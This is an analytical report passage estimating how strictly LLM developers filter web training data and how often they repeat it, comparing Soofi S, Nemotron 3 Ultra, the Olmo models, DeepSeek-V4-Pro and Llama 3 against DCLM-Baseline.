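For the first phase of training Soofi S, Droste and colleagues started with 16.35 trillion tokens and repeated some sources to get 23.05 trillion. About half of the larger total came from three releases of Nemotron-CC, which sort web pages into quality tiers. The developers repeated the high-quality and synthetic tiers between two and six times and left out the medium tier. Good German text was scarcer, and they repeated one set of German web pages 8.4 times.

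Nvidia filtered much the same web data less strictly. Its mixture for Nemotron 3 Ultra includes the medium tier, both as original pages and in rewritten form. In the first release of Nemotron-CC, the top two tiers contain 24% of the distinct web tokens, and adding the medium tier raises this to 70%. By that measure, Nvidia's filter kept almost three times as much text as the German consortium's.

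Soofi S had a stricter filter than Nemotron 3 Ultra but trained on more text, 26.7 trillion tokens compared with 20 trillion. Its developers made up for the discarded text by repeating data and adding other sources. An outsider who compared only the training totals would probably guess that Nemotron 3 Ultra had the stricter filter.

### A test on two Olmo models

The research institute that develops the Olmo models publishes its training data, so the models can be used to test the inference. Suppose the institute had disclosed only that Olmo 3 was trained on one pass over 5.93 trillion tokens, 76% of them from web pages. That is 4.5 trillion web tokens, 1.2 times the size of DCLM-Baseline. An outsider would probably conclude that the developers had used a filter about as strict as DCLM-Baseline's and repeated hardly any data.

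The training mix drew on 3.15 billion of the pool's 9.67 billion web documents, about a third, whereas the DCLM-Baseline classifier accepts a tenth. If the chosen documents were of average length, they contained about 2.7 trillion tokens, so the model trained on each of them 1.7 times on average. The developers allowed up to seven copies of the best pages, and the "one epoch" was a single pass over a mix that already contained these copies.

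The same inference works for the previous model, OLMo 2. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), OLMo 2's web pages came from DCLM-Baseline itself, and the largest version made 1.5 passes over a mix of about 4 trillion tokens. That version trained on 6 trillion tokens, almost the same as Olmo 3, but the institute that made both models used quite different filters for them.

Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web documents are only 1.2% of the raw crawl, which on its own would make the filter seem extremely strict.

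### Where the errors come from

An outsider who wants to estimate how often a developer repeated a strictly filtered dataset needs more than the total. The calculation is

passes = T × w × (1 − s) × k/U

where T is the total number of training tokens, w is the share that comes from the English web, s is the synthetic share of that web text, and U is the size of the filtered dataset. The factor k converts the developer's tokens into the tokens used to measure U.

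For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, T is 33 trillion, but DeepSeek gives no figures for w and s. Suppose that w is between 25% and 50%, s is between 0 and 30%, and k is between 0.8 and 1.2. If U is DCLM-Baseline's published 3.8 trillion tokens, the estimate is 1.2 to 5.2 passes. If U is its 1.0 trillion distinct tokens, the estimate is about 5 to 20 passes. Both ranges assume that DeepSeek used a filter similar to DCLM-Baseline's, which is what an outsider would want to find out.

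The share of training tokens that came from the web is often the largest source of error. Dividing Llama 3's full 15.6 trillion tokens by 3.8 trillion suggests about four passes, but counting only the half that Meta classed as general knowledge gives two. The true number could be more than two if much of the mathematics came from web pages, or less if books made up much of the general knowledge. A developer may also have its own crawler. Olmo 3, for example, got 13.6% of its tokens from academic PDFs that its developer collected itself.

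Differences between tokenizers can shift the result by a fifth or more. *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion training tokens in the developer's own tokenizer, but the same text would be more than 15 trillion in some others. Even the detailed list for Soofi S mixes tokenizers, because Droste and colleagues took most of the source sizes from the datasets' public descriptions. They warn that these sizes are approximate. Their counts of the tokens used in training are exact.

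Developers can also change the filter during training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes switching to mostly high-quality sources after 80% of the training tokens. Solar Open's developers moved from broad, noisy text to carefully selected text, and raised the synthetic share to as much as 64% in later phases. Such models have no single retention rate, because the last stage is filtered more strictly than the run as a whole.

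Developers may repeat text other than web pages. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes expanding a pool of 8.7 trillion tokens to 10.64 trillion by repeating good science and code. An outsider might easily attribute the extra 1.9 trillion tokens to a looser web filter.

### Whether frontier filters are near the limit

Frontier developers may have already captured most of what filtering can save at their scale. The best support comes from a comparison with Llama 3.1, whose training text is private. Su and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, of which 7.2 trillion came from their public dataset. It averaged 64.7 on ten tests, compared with 64.2 for Meta's model of the same size and training length. On MMLU, it scored 70.3 to Meta's 65.3. These scores show no sign that Meta had a much better private filter. The test is indirect, though, because the models'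 training recipes also differed and Nvidia's text included rewritten pages.

Some developers also rely heavily on public data. Nvidia's public collection makes up about 70% of Motif 3's corpus, and Droste and colleagues say that outsiders could reconstruct about 99% of the mixture for Soofi S. Neither developer seems likely to have a large secret advantage in filtering. Youtu-LLM's developers report that, in a small experiment, 80 billion tokens selected by their own filter gave better results than 100 billion unselected tokens, in half the training steps. That suggests a roughly twofold saving, which is within the range of published results.

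Mohri and colleagues point out that DCLM-Baseline is too small to train a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters, even with repetition. Nvidia's decision to keep the medium tier may therefore be close to optimal at that scale.

Alternatively, companies may be keeping larger gains secret, or may still have large gains to make. BETR, a public method, already has a multiplier of 1.8 over the DCLM-Baseline classifier in models with at most 7 billion parameters. A frontier company can run many more experiments at larger scales and has a strong incentive to keep a good result secret. DeepSeek's account of its web filters also suggests that the company was still finding ways to improve them in 2026. Neither point is direct evidence of a large gain. Companies would also be secretive if they wanted to avoid copyright claims or hide an ordinary pipeline.

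We can be perhaps 95% confident that the largest runs do not consist mainly of one pass over text filtered as strictly as DCLM-Baseline, because there is too little of that text. For developers that publish technical reports, we can be roughly 70% confident that their filters save no more than twice as much compute as the best public ones.

That would not necessarily put them near the limit, because the best public filters may be well short of it. It is less likely, perhaps 40%, that even these relatively open developers' filters have captured most of the possible saving. There is too little public information about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to say whether theirs are likely to have done so. One controlled comparison of a private filter and a public one on the same pool would be more informative than all the token totals above.
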